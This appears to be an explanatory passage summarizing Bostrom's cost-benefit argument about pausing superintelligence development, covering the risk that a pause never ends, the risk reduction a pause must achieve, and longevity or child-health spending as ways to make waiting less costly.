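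People might extend a pause forever without intending to. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps waiting another minute. Each delay seems reasonable, and the swimmer never gets in. Competition would probably prevent an endless pause, unless a single company or an international body controlled the launch.

Even a small chance that a pause never ends greatly increases how much the pause must reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose a successful launch gives people 1,400 more years of life, compared with 40 if there is never a launch. If a one-year pause has a 1% chance of never ending, it has to cut a 10% transition risk by about 1.6 percentage points, instead of the 0.7 needed if the pause is certain to end. If the chance is 10%, the pause isn't worthwhile even if it removes the whole transition risk. Taking the impersonal view does little to reduce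 this problem if background risk would eventually destroy a civilization without superintelligence.

Supporters of a pause can reply that later generations could lift a ban, whereas extinction is permanent. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who propose a global ban of unlimited length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. The reply is fair on the impersonal view, but lifting a ban later wouldn't help people who had already died.

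### Making the wait less deadly

Supporters of delay can also offer to fund longevity research directly, since people who live longer lose less by waiting. If the death rate were halved, a year of delay would need to reduce risk by only half as much to be worthwhile, or about 0.34 percentage points at a transition risk of 10%.

The research may take a long time to reduce deaths, as Bostrom warns, but some lives are much easier to save. Each year 4.9 million children die before the age of five, and most of them could be saved with existing care. Saving all 4.9 million would lower the world's yearly deaths by about 8%, and would be worth doing regardless of what happens with AI.

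Longevity research may need better AI. If existing systems can speed it up, companies could slow work on more capable models without giving up much medical progress. But if cures for aging require models close to superintelligence, building those models would carry much of the risk that the delay was supposed to reduce.
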